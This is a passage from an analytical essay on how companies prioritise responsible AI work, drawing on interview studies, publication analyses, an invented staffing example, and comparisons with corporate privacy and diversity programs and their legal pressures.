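The law was the most effective argument. One participant said that if a single lawyer declares a change a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Some companies had entire teams documenting their models or making ad delivery fairer, because privacy and civil rights laws required it or might soon.

The quality argument works when a fix also pleases users. Businesses don't want to buy a chatbot that invents facts or insults people, so a team working on those problems has little trouble getting support. At social media companies, ethics staff looked for fairness measures that kept people on the platform or even increased their engagement. Some used the language of quality to avoid arguing about values, while others believed that ethical AI simply meant AI that works equally well for everyone.

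The business case for ethics work gets weaker as the number of affected users shrinks. One engineer wanted to promote better posts about local communities, but the product team saw only a "little sliver of content" that wouldn't improve its main numbers. A focus on user experience can also lead to bad decisions. At one company, product leaders wanted to show less political and civic content of every kind to make the platform more entertaining, and an integrity team had to point out that some of it was valuable to society. Similarly, blocking any output that mentions certain identities spares the company some embarrassment but also erases those groups from the product.

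In a crisis, such as a scandal or a tense election, companies let ethics staff act fast and overrule more objections than usual. This extra power is temporary, but the work it allows can continue afterward. One engineer's team built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during high-risk periods, and this grew into a broader project. Waiting for a crisis is still a bad way to set priorities. Participants working on generative AI at different companies said that people inside the company already knew about some problems that dominated the news after a launch, but the company hadn't made fixing them a priority.

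### Measuring a harm is easier than fixing it

The participants could describe in detail how they found and measured problems. But when Ahlawat and her colleagues asked what product teams then decided, many admitted they didn't know much about it.

Ethics teams can usually measure unfairness without disrupting other teams' work. At one social media company, the ethics team had no data on users' race or sex, so it devised a simple measure of how unequal individual users' experiences were. At a global company with hundreds of user groups to compare, the team looked for summary figures, such as how much a model's performance varied between groups. Neither project required a product team to change its plans. Mitigating unfairness usually does, and the product team decides whether to go ahead.

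Technology companies usually test a change by showing it to some users and comparing them with users who don't see it, which is called an A/B test. At one company, the ethics team got a fairness measure added to the standard system for these tests, so engineers could see it next to the business results. But a participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

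An applied scientist at a company with clear AI guidelines and a formal release process recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should make the final decision because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Many other participants also saw their role as providing information. That view is defensible, but it means their job is done once the product team has the results, even if the harm continues.

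Ethics staff also need the product team's help to measure a harm properly. One product team gave them no way to test the version customers would use, so the ethics staff had to write programs to collect the product's outputs from outside.

Formal release processes did help. At companies that had them, senior leaders read the paperwork closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Ethics staff could insist on essential changes before a release and schedule the rest for later versions. Some companies also built filters for harmful content once and made them available to every product team, a form of mitigation that works on a large scale and changes a product's design the least.

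### Quick fixes

When product teams do act on a finding, they often apply what participants called a "band-aid", which reduces the harm users see but leaves its cause in the data or the model. The scientist quoted above thought teams would do this "9 times out of 10" if nobody from responsible AI was involved. One company introduced a list of blocked words across all its systems before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems.

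Product teams have reason to prefer quick fixes, since their goals typically cover between two weeks and three months. Collecting better data can take longer than that, and a project that spans several planning periods can be dropped in any of them. Ethics staff adapt to this. One participant, who found that product teams nearly always considered responsible AI at the very end of development, concentrated on fixes still possible then instead of recommending new data.

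A quick fix, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, can protect people immediately, while retraining the model might take months. But once the filter is in place, the problem no longer looks urgent, and the product team moves on to new features.

Negotiations can also push protections toward the parts of a product where they least hurt the business. One ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as an exciting feature to sell, but it accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

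### From ethics to compliance

A few participants said that a significant portion of their team's goals had moved to legal compliance. This left too few people to work on explainability (helping users understand why a system produced a result) and on giving users more control. One participant, who had worked on transparency before the shift, said the team was now doing the right thing for the business and the law, but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

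Only about three of the 26 described such a shift, so it may not be common. But something similar happened at Facebook, where bias became the responsible AI team's priority after executives began to fear accusations of bias. An interviewee at a large manufacturer told Wang and colleagues that privacy assessments and bias tests got "lots of great traction", while the effects of AI on workers were "murkier". The interviewee attributed this to people already understanding privacy and fairness. Companies may therefore favor work on some harms partly because they know how to address them, and not only because the work is profitable.

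### An invented example

This invented example shows how a company can narrow its ethics work without anyone opposing ethics. A responsible AI team has 10 staff-months available and five possible projects. Each project has one score for the harm it would reduce and another for its value to the business.

| Project | Cost in staff-months | Harm reduced | Business value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Test the model for bias | 4 | 3 | 6 |
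| B. Write legal documents | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| C. Add a filter for harmful outputs | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D. Collect better data for a small language group | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| E. Advise the company to drop a feature | 4 | 7 | −5 |

Managers who want the most business value choose A, B and C, which add 15 points of value and reduce harm by 6. A team that wants to reduce harm as much as possible chooses D and E, which reduce harm by 15 but lower business value by 4 points. Either choice takes all 10 staff-months.

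The two lists have nothing in common, but the managers in the first case approved three of the team's five proposals. Anyone counting finished projects would think the team was doing well.

A compromise is to choose A and D, which together take 10 staff-months, reduce harm by 11 and are worth 7 points to the business. Managers would accept this if they only required the team to be worth its cost overall. They would reject it if they always wanted the most valuable list, because A, B and C together are worth more than twice as much to the business. So a business case does less damage when managers use it to justify the team's budget than when they use it to choose every project.

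The team that chooses D and E loses the company money, so it might not last. Suppose the same choices come up every year. If managers close that team after one year but keep the team that does A, B and C for three, the D and E team reduces harm by 15 in total and the A, B and C team by 18. This is the best argument for accepting a narrower job, but it depends on the narrower team lasting longer.

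Now suppose a new law fines the company 10 points if it skips D. Doing A, B and C is then worth 5, while A and D are still worth 7. The managers switch to A and D, and the team's harm reduction rises from 6 to 11 without any more staff.

Before the law, A, B and C were worth 8 points more than A and D, so the company would rather pay a fine of less than 8 than comply. If regulators caught only half of the companies that broke the law, a fine of 10 would cost offenders 5 on average, and the managers would go back to A, B and C.

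The effect of a law also depends on what it requires. A fine for skipping the legal documents in project B would change nothing, because the company was going to write them anyway. A law can also displace useful work that it doesn't cover. When the managers switch to D, they drop the output filter, which would have reduced harm by 2. Nobody does E in any of these cases, and a law would need a fine of more than 11 points to make E worthwhile.

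### How much the law changes in practice

Privacy law seems to have affected which responsible AI concerns practitioners prioritize. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared how practitioners rank these concerns. Privacy came first in all four, which Deng and colleagues attribute largely to regulation, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. European practitioners were also consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and many had learned about it from the European Union's data protection law.

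Deng and his colleagues report that the prospect of regulation often led companies to write internal policies, create jobs and set aside money. This makes it more plausible that Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI in March 2023 partly because managers expected the EU's AI Act.

Many researchers who interview ethics staff recommend regulation. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, did so in a policy brief based on the interviews by Ali and colleagues. Ahlawat and her colleagues also concluded that legal requirements were the most effective way to change what product teams do. The interviews are strong testimony about what gets a manager's attention, but ethics staff would gain influence from such rules. The interviews are also weaker evidence of whether the people affected by the products were better off.

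Evidence from industries that already have such laws is less encouraging. A few of the studies Deng and his colleagues reviewed looked at finance, health care and hiring, which have long had laws against discrimination. Organizations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Legal scholars call this symbolic compliance, meaning that a company sets up the committees and paperwork a rule seems to require but leaves its products much the same.

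Vague rules make this easier, and so do rules that require only a procedure. Ahlawat and her colleagues therefore want specific standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability in sensitive areas, with real penalties for missing them. Deng and his colleagues would require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found. Either approach would be closer to requiring project D than project B. But AI changes quickly, so a specific standard can soon be out of date. Deng and his colleagues suggest putting the details in annexes that regulators can update without a new law.

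Competition for staff is another source of pressure. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 companies and linked them to data such as job postings. They argue that companies commit to such principles to attract AI scientists, who tend to be strong advocates of responsible AI. That would explain why companies publish principles, but it would explain less about which projects they fund, since job applicants can easily read a list of principles but can't see which of a team's proposals managers turned down.

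### More testing, but still a low priority

The review by Deng and his colleagues shows how Ahlawat's 2023 interviews compare with other research. It covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. The complaint appears in the earliest studies, from 2019, and in some of the latest.

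Yet the same review describes considerable progress since 2023. In earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, and some who found a bias did so by chance or after an informal chat with a colleague. In later studies, many companies had standard testing procedures, and some teams looked for bias in the data before building anything. Jobs with "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" in the title became more common, and some managers now judged employees partly on documentation goals. Before 2022, few practitioners knew about the free software packages for measuring bias, though IBM, Microsoft and Google had all released them. By 2023, many were using such tools in their daily work.

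Some of the difference could come from researchers interviewing different people each time. One study avoided this by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too said that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

The two findings are compatible if most of the progress was in measurement. A company can test every model and document every result at modest cost while its product teams still decide what to fix. In several studies, the staff themselves feared that their work was turning into a "check-the-box" exercise because they had too little time to do it properly.

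Running more fairness tests doesn't always lead to a better evaluation. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what each one meant, then picked results that made the model look fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other information, such as a person's job or first name. Most available tools examine a finished model's output and help less with earlier decisions, such as which data to collect and how to label it.

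Even so, a company that measures a harm is better placed to fix it later than one that doesn't, and an employee who wants it fixed has evidence. The weak point is the company's decision about whether to act on the result, which few of these studies could observe directly.

The review covers 120 studies, but several may describe the same few employers. Of these studies, 106 relied at least partly on interviews, and researchers who ask ethics staff about obstacles will naturally hear about obstacles. Only two used controlled experiments. About 80 percent included participants from the United States, while just nine studies had any from Asia. Few looked specifically at generative AI, so the review offers little evidence about how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic set their priorities.

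The progress the review reports also calls for caution. After the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, researchers looking for responsible AI staff would mostly have found them at companies that still employed some, which would make the field look more professional than it was. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has often answered critics by pointing to its own formal processes. But the review gives as much space to failures as to progress, so it shows no obvious bias toward the industry.

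### What companies publish

Research papers offer evidence that doesn't depend on interviews. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) collected about 680,000 papers that companies with AI patents published between 2010 and 2022, and 5.3 million from 100 leading universities. They trained software to recognize papers on responsible AI and checked 500 of its decisions by hand, of which 92.4 percent were right.

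Of the 519 companies that had published AI research, 34.5 percent had published on responsible AI. Among the biggest publishers of AI research, companies devoted a smaller share of their papers to responsible AI than universities did. But IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible AI research at rates similar to those of elite universities, and half of the 50 most-cited papers from the field's main conferences had at least one author from industry.

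Ahmed and his colleagues also compared research subjects, using the abstracts of 391 papers written entirely by company researchers and 10,408 written entirely by academics. Companies concentrated on explainability, fairness and the accuracy of models. They wrote less about human rights, moral questions and the environment. The environment was one of the subjects of *Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Both groups wrote about privacy. The companies' favorite subjects help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator, as the narrowing claim predicts. But those subjects are also technical, and companies employ many engineers and few philosophers, so they might have made similar choices without commercial pressure.

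The study's evidence on products is weaker. Patents cited 88 responsible AI papers by company researchers, compared with 7,532 of their other AI papers. Ahmed and his colleagues take this as a sign that responsible AI research has little influence on what companies sell. But part of the gap exists because there were few responsible AI papers to cite. Patents also miss research that a company uses to cancel a feature or improve a review, because neither produces an invention to patent.

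Those data end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied generative AI papers written between January 2020 and March 2025 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject.

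In this sample, safety and reliability made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. The two studies count different things, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Ahmed and his colleagues. Strauss and his colleagues looked only at leading AI companies, and their definition of safety and reliability includes alignment. Every company that sells a chatbot needs alignment research, because a model that doesn't follow instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

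The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They lost interest in bias, and by the end of the period only the universities were paying attention to it. Just 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with the riskier aspects of AI in everyday use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or invented facts. Strauss and his colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company that studies the harm its product does may discourage customers, attract regulators or supply evidence for a lawsuit.

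The universities' figure was only 6 percent, though, and they had no products to protect. Strauss and his colleagues point out that outside researchers can't get the data they need, such as records of how people use chatbots and what goes wrong. If so, academics have reason to publish this research but lack the data, which is held by companies with little reason to publish. Some researchers may also have chosen alignment because they thought it more urgent as models became more capable.

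Publications are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Strauss and his colleagues left out the safety reports that companies issue with new models, and they identified papers on the riskier subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. A company may also study a harm thoroughly and keep the results to itself. Acting on those results would protect its users, but nobody outside the company could check.

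The change in topics suggests that the kind of ethics work that suits a business can change. In 2018 Facebook's executives favored research on bias because it let them answer their critics without changing the feed. By 2025 the leading AI companies had largely stopped publishing on bias in generative AI, although it was by then one of the easiest harms to measure. They were competing to make their models more capable and obedient, and alignment research helped with that.

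## Privacy and diversity programs that were also sold as good business

Responsible AI teams are too new for anyone to see what a business case does to a program over decades, but privacy and diversity programs are older. Large American companies have employed chief privacy officers since about 2000, and managers have argued since the late 1980s that a diverse workforce raises profits. Researchers have also run experiments on how people respond to business and moral arguments for diversity and other social causes, but they have run few such experiments on responsible AI.

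### Privacy officers with influence

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2011) interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. American privacy law looked weak at the time because, outside fields such as health and credit, it mostly required companies only to keep the promises in their own privacy policies. But these officers saw their job as preventing uses of data that would violate customers' expectations, even uses that customers had technically agreed to.

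Bamberger and Mulligan traced this to several pressures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without having listed them in advance. Advocates and reporters publicized abuses, and privacy officers had become a profession whose members learned from each other. Because the law was vague, a manager couldn't look up whether it allowed a new use of data, so she needed a privacy officer who could predict how regulators and customers would react.

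Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the study to Germany, France, Spain and the UK, and told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed engineers and regulators. *Privacy on the Ground* reports that privacy management was strongest in the United States and Germany, where the rules were more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were stricter, companies tended to set up compliance processes without making privacy part of how they worked.

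This is the best case for selling ethics as good business, because the officers got a say in decisions by helping the company keep its customers' trust. But leaders of a profession are likely to have more influence than its ordinary members and to think well of their own achievements.

Ari Waldman (2018), a law professor, built on this research by studying the engineers who design products. Many had a narrow idea of privacy, such as keeping data secure or giving users notice, and had little contact with the privacy office. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms selling privacy software, and watched product demonstrations. He concluded that companies and regulators were mistaking training sessions, audits and paper trails for actual privacy. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), he called these measures "really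 just window dressing".

Waldman goes further in *Industry Unbound*, arguing that privacy staff who sincerely care about privacy end up serving data collection. Suppose a team wants its weather app to record where users go all day. A privacy officer who objects may not hear about the next project. If she suggests a consent screen and a rule for deleting old records, the team will thank her and the app will be somewhat better. But the company will still collect the location data, and it will have documents showing that a privacy officer approved it.

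These findings conflict less than they seem to. A privacy officer can have real influence over how a company stores and shares data but almost none over how much it collects, particularly if the company makes its money from advertising. Solove, who also interviewed Waldman for his TeachPrivacy blog, agreed that privacy programs have serious shortcomings but thought many of them were generally a good thing. Interviews can't settle that disagreement because they can't show what the same companies would have done without privacy staff.

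### How company procedures come to count as compliance

Waldman borrowed his explanation from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had studied discrimination at work. She called the process "legal endogeneity". "Endogenous" means coming from within, and her point was that the companies a law regulates help decide what it means. The process works as follows:

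1. Lawmakers pass a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but didn't define it.
2. Companies don't know exactly what they have to do, so they create visible procedures, such as a written policy, an equal opportunity office and a process for complaints.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers come to treat the law mainly as a risk of being sued. They may handle a complaint about discrimination as a clash of personalities. Meanwhile, other companies copy the procedures until any responsible employer is expected to have them.
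4. An employee sues, and the employer points to its procedures. Judges can rarely observe discrimination directly, so they accept the procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they work.
5. Other companies learn that the procedures are enough to win in court, and they have little reason to do more.

Edelman and her colleagues tested this on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures. Some deference is reasonable, because a working complaints process helps employees, and employers would be less likely to set one up if courts gave them no credit for it. Deference becomes a problem when courts give the same credit to a process that nobody dares to use.

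Facebook's 2012 agreement with the FTC required regular outside assessments of its privacy program. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that the program's controls were working effectively, although by then Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

Something similar could happen under the new laws that require AI companies to publish their own safety policies. A company may satisfy such a law by writing a weak policy and following it. Courts have had little chance to rule on these laws, so it is too early to say whether judges will treat the policies as proof of reasonable care.

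Edelman's theory supports calls for more specific standards in AI law, but specific rules can produce paperwork too, as the French and Spanish companies show.

### Job seekers and the business case for diversity

In *The business case for diversity backfires*, Georgeac and Rattan (2022) studied how making a business case for diversity affects the people it is about. They first used an algorithm to classify the diversity statements on Fortune 500 companies' websites. About 78 percent of the companies made a business case, for instance that people from different backgrounds bring different skills and so improve performance. Fewer than 5 percent made a fairness case, that diversity is the right thing to do.

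They then ran five online experiments with about 2,500 people. Each participant read a randomly assigned statement, supposedly from a company, and said how much they thought they would belong there and how interested they were in joining.

| Participants | Number | Effect of the business case |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ professionals | 151 | Lower expected belonging and less interest in the company than with the fairness case |
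| Job seekers in science and technology | 371 | The same for women, but not for men |
| Job seekers in science and technology | 509 | The same for women, who also worried more about being stereotyped |
| African American students | 480 | Lower expected belonging than with the fairness case or no justification |
| African American and white participants | 1,019 | The same for African Americans, even when the statements differed very little |

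The business case seems to put people off because it suggests the company expects something from them as members of a group. Georgeac and Rattan, in *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, describe the worry of being treated as "the Black Engineer" rather than just as the engineer on the team. Majority groups showed no difference in some studies and a similar negative reaction in others.

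But a plain statement of commitment with no justification did better than both the fairness case and the business case in the studies that included one. Georgeac told Time that the fairness case was about half as harmful as the business case. Any justification may lead readers to wonder why the company thinks it needs one.

Georgeac also described an experiment in which women read one of the two statements before a practice interview for a consulting job. Interviewers who didn't know which statement each woman had read gave lower ratings to the women who had read the business case. Men's ratings didn't differ by statement. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because the statement affected how people performed.

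Most of the other results concern what people expected of a company they had never worked for, whereas employees know much more about their company than a paragraph on its website could tell them. A 2024 survey of 6,800 employees, reported in Catalyst's *How to Talk About Diversity With Employees to Achieve Your Company's Objectives*, found that people felt more included if their employers made either the business case or the fairness case for diversity, though the link was stronger for the fairness case. The business case was also linked to less intention to stay. Companies that talk about diversity may also do more about it, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the words.

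In responsible AI, these results are more relevant to recruitment than to the people a system affects. Someone denied a loan by a bank's model probably doesn't know how the bank justified its fairness tests internally, but companies publish AI principles partly to attract scientists. Nobody seems to have tested whether those scientists are put off by a company that says it values safety because customers do.

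### Persuading managers

Like many responsible AI staff, employees who push for social causes tend to believe that managers respond best to economic arguments. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues tested that belief in three surveys and an experiment in *The money or the morals?* (2019). They concluded that moral language works best, especially when the employee connects the issue to the organization's values or mission.

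*Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, an account from Mayer's business school, Michigan Ross, describes two of the surveys. In one, 141 working adults recalled whether they had ever raised a social issue with management. Almost half had, and they reported the most success with moral arguments that fit the company's mission. In the other, which covered 88 employee-manager pairs, employees reported which arguments they had used, and their managers judged how persuasive they were and whether the organization had acted. Moral language that fit the mission again worked best. Moral language alone and economic language were less effective.

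The second survey avoids a weakness of the interviews with ethics staff, because the people who heard the arguments judged them. But the employees chose their own arguments, and they may have used moral language mainly with managers who were already sympathetic.

The experiment, the only one of the four studies that controlled the arguments, removed that problem and got a different result. In it, 170 adults imagined that they supervised workers at a manufacturing company and that one worker had suggested a green technology. They found the economic argument for it more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer thought they might have answered according to how they believed managers should decide. That is plausible, since they were playing a role, but the explanation came after the result. The paper counts all four studies as support for its hypothesis, which is partly about how moral language and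 a company's mission work together, and not just about whether moral arguments are more persuasive than economic ones.

The benefit of moral language also appears modest. In *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, a conference talk on early results, Mayer (2016) showed the ratings on a chart whose axis runs only from 5 to 6, so even the best combination gained less than a point. He also presented three studies of how managers responded to diversity statements when hiring. The business case worked better with white men, and the moral case worked better with women and members of minorities. An advocate may therefore want to find out who will make the decision before choosing an argument.

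Mayer and his colleagues found that moral language worked by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing, not by inspiring them. An engineer could try this by quoting her company's published AI principles to a manager who is about to break one. The manager would find it hard to dismiss her as someone bringing her private politics to work. But she can only do this while the company keeps those principles, and Google has dropped its ban on weapons.

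### The retreat from diversity programs

American companies quickly expanded their diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Hiring of chief diversity officers grew by 169 percent between 2019 and 2022, according to LinkedIn figures in *Reexamining the Business and Legal Cases for Corporate DEI*. Hiring of other employees may have changed much less. Larcker, McClure and colleagues estimated in *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* that a public controversy over diversity led a company to increase the diversity of its hiring by only 0.8 percentage points, mostly in junior jobs.

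In January 2025 President Trump returned to office and ordered federal contractors to certify that they had no illegal diversity programs. The Justice Department then began using the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors whose programs it considered discriminatory. In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay more than $17 million to settle such a case, without admitting wrongdoing. The government had objected to bonuses tied to demographic targets and to rules about who should be on interview lists, some dating back to 2019.

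Companies had adopted many of these practices partly to show that they obeyed discrimination law, as Edelman's theory describes. The government was now treating some of the practices as evidence that companies had broken that law, so legal risk, which had been an argument for diversity programs, became an argument for cutting them.

*Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges and its Impact*, by Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy, tracks references to diversity in the annual reports that large American companies in the S&P 500 index file with regulators. In 2024, 97 percent of the reports mentioned diversity in some way, and 90 percent used "DEI" or a similar term. Among the 417 companies that filed in the first three months of 2026, the figures were 55 percent and 8 percent.

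Some of this was only a change of vocabulary. Of the companies that still discussed the subject in 2026, 75 percent wrote about "inclusion" and 53 percent about "culture". According to HR Dive, the share of S&P 500 companies reporting that a board committee oversaw diversity rose from 72 to 79 percent in 2025. In EHS Today's *Most Companies Still Committed to DEI* (2026), Joy Ohm of Catalyst, a group that promotes women at work, said that DEI was evolving, not dying. Decoupling usually means that a company says more than it does, but here a company may be doing more than it admits. The responsible AI advocates who dropped the term "responsible AI" and carried on with the work did something similar.

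But other changes went beyond wording. Governance Intelligence reported that the share of the top 100 companies tying executives' pay to diversity goals fell from 83 percent in 2023 to 45 percent in 2025. Fox News (2026) reported that 131 Fortune 500 companies submitted their policies for the Human Rights Campaign's rating of gay and transgender equality in 2026, down from 377 a year earlier. Results also became harder to check. Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025) found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing the number of women on their boards had dropped from 91 to 60 percent in a year.

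Trump's policies can't explain all of the retreat. 50/50 Women on Boards' *2026 State of Board Leadership* (2026) covers the Russell 3000, an index of nearly all sizable American public companies. Women received 41 percent of new board seats in 2022, 34.2 percent in 2024 and 22.7 percent in the year to June 2026. The decline was well under way before the 2024 election. By then, public pressure after Floyd's murder had probably faded, just as it faded after some of the scandals that had led companies to hire AI ethicists.

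### Did the business case turn out to be false?

One explanation for the retreat is that diversity had never been profitable, so companies dropped it as soon as they had an excuse. In an article carried by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Robin Ely and David Thomas wrote that scholars have rarely found that more diversity improves financial results, but that it can lead to better work and decisions under certain conditions.

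Investors, however, seem to have thought the programs were worth something. In December 2021, Florida announced a law restricting diversity programs at private companies. Briscoe-Tran and Siegel (2025), in *Do investors value DEI?*, found that affected companies lost between 0.4 and 1.2 percent of their market value compared with others, or $40 million to $120 million for a company worth $10 billion. The effect reversed when a court blocked the law in August 2022. Investors may have been reacting partly to the prospect of lawsuits and political interference, but this is still some of the best evidence that the business case was right.

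CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them* describes a study from August 2026 that compared companies before and after Trump's order. Those that kept their programs, such as Apple and Costco, did as well in revenue and stock returns as those that cut them, such as Target and Walmart. The companies chose whether to keep their programs, so those that did may have had less to fear from the government. The average result also reveals little about a company's risk of ending up like IBM. Even so, investors and shoppers don't appear to have forced companies to cut their programs.

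For the protection claim, the order of events matters more than the exact value of diversity. Most large companies had made a business case for diversity, and investors appeared to believe it, but many companies cut back anyway once the government made the programs riskier to keep. It is unclear whether a moral case would have lasted longer. Fewer than 25 of the Fortune 500 had made one, which leaves few companies to compare, and a moral commitment might not have survived the threat of a federal lawsuit either.

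### How far the comparison with AI goes

Privacy officers, diversity officers and responsible AI staff all depend on managers who have other goals. Their successes are also hard to measure, so companies count training sessions and completed reviews instead. Judges and regulators also have trouble telling whether these activities work. Edelman's theory should therefore apply fairly well to responsible AI.

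The EU's data protection law requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to dismiss or penalize that officer for doing the job. Responsible AI staff have no such protection. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could dispute the company's account in public, but they couldn't appeal to a law written for people in their position.

The law can also shift for or against such programs. Privacy rules have mostly become stricter over the past 20 years, while the American government turned against diversity programs within months. Either could happen to AI safety. California and New York have passed laws that support it, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can also punish a company for setting limits.

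Some AI harms, such as a chatbot's invented facts, are also product faults, so companies have a reason to fix them under any government. This is rarely true of privacy or diversity problems. For example, a weather app that tracks its users forecasts the weather just as well as one that doesn't. If this difference matters, companies under political pressure are likely to keep their work on reliability and cut their work on bias, which critics can easily associate with diversity programs. Strauss and his colleagues found a drop in company papers on bias, which seems to fit this prediction, but their data end only two months after Trump's order, so most of the drop must have had another cause.
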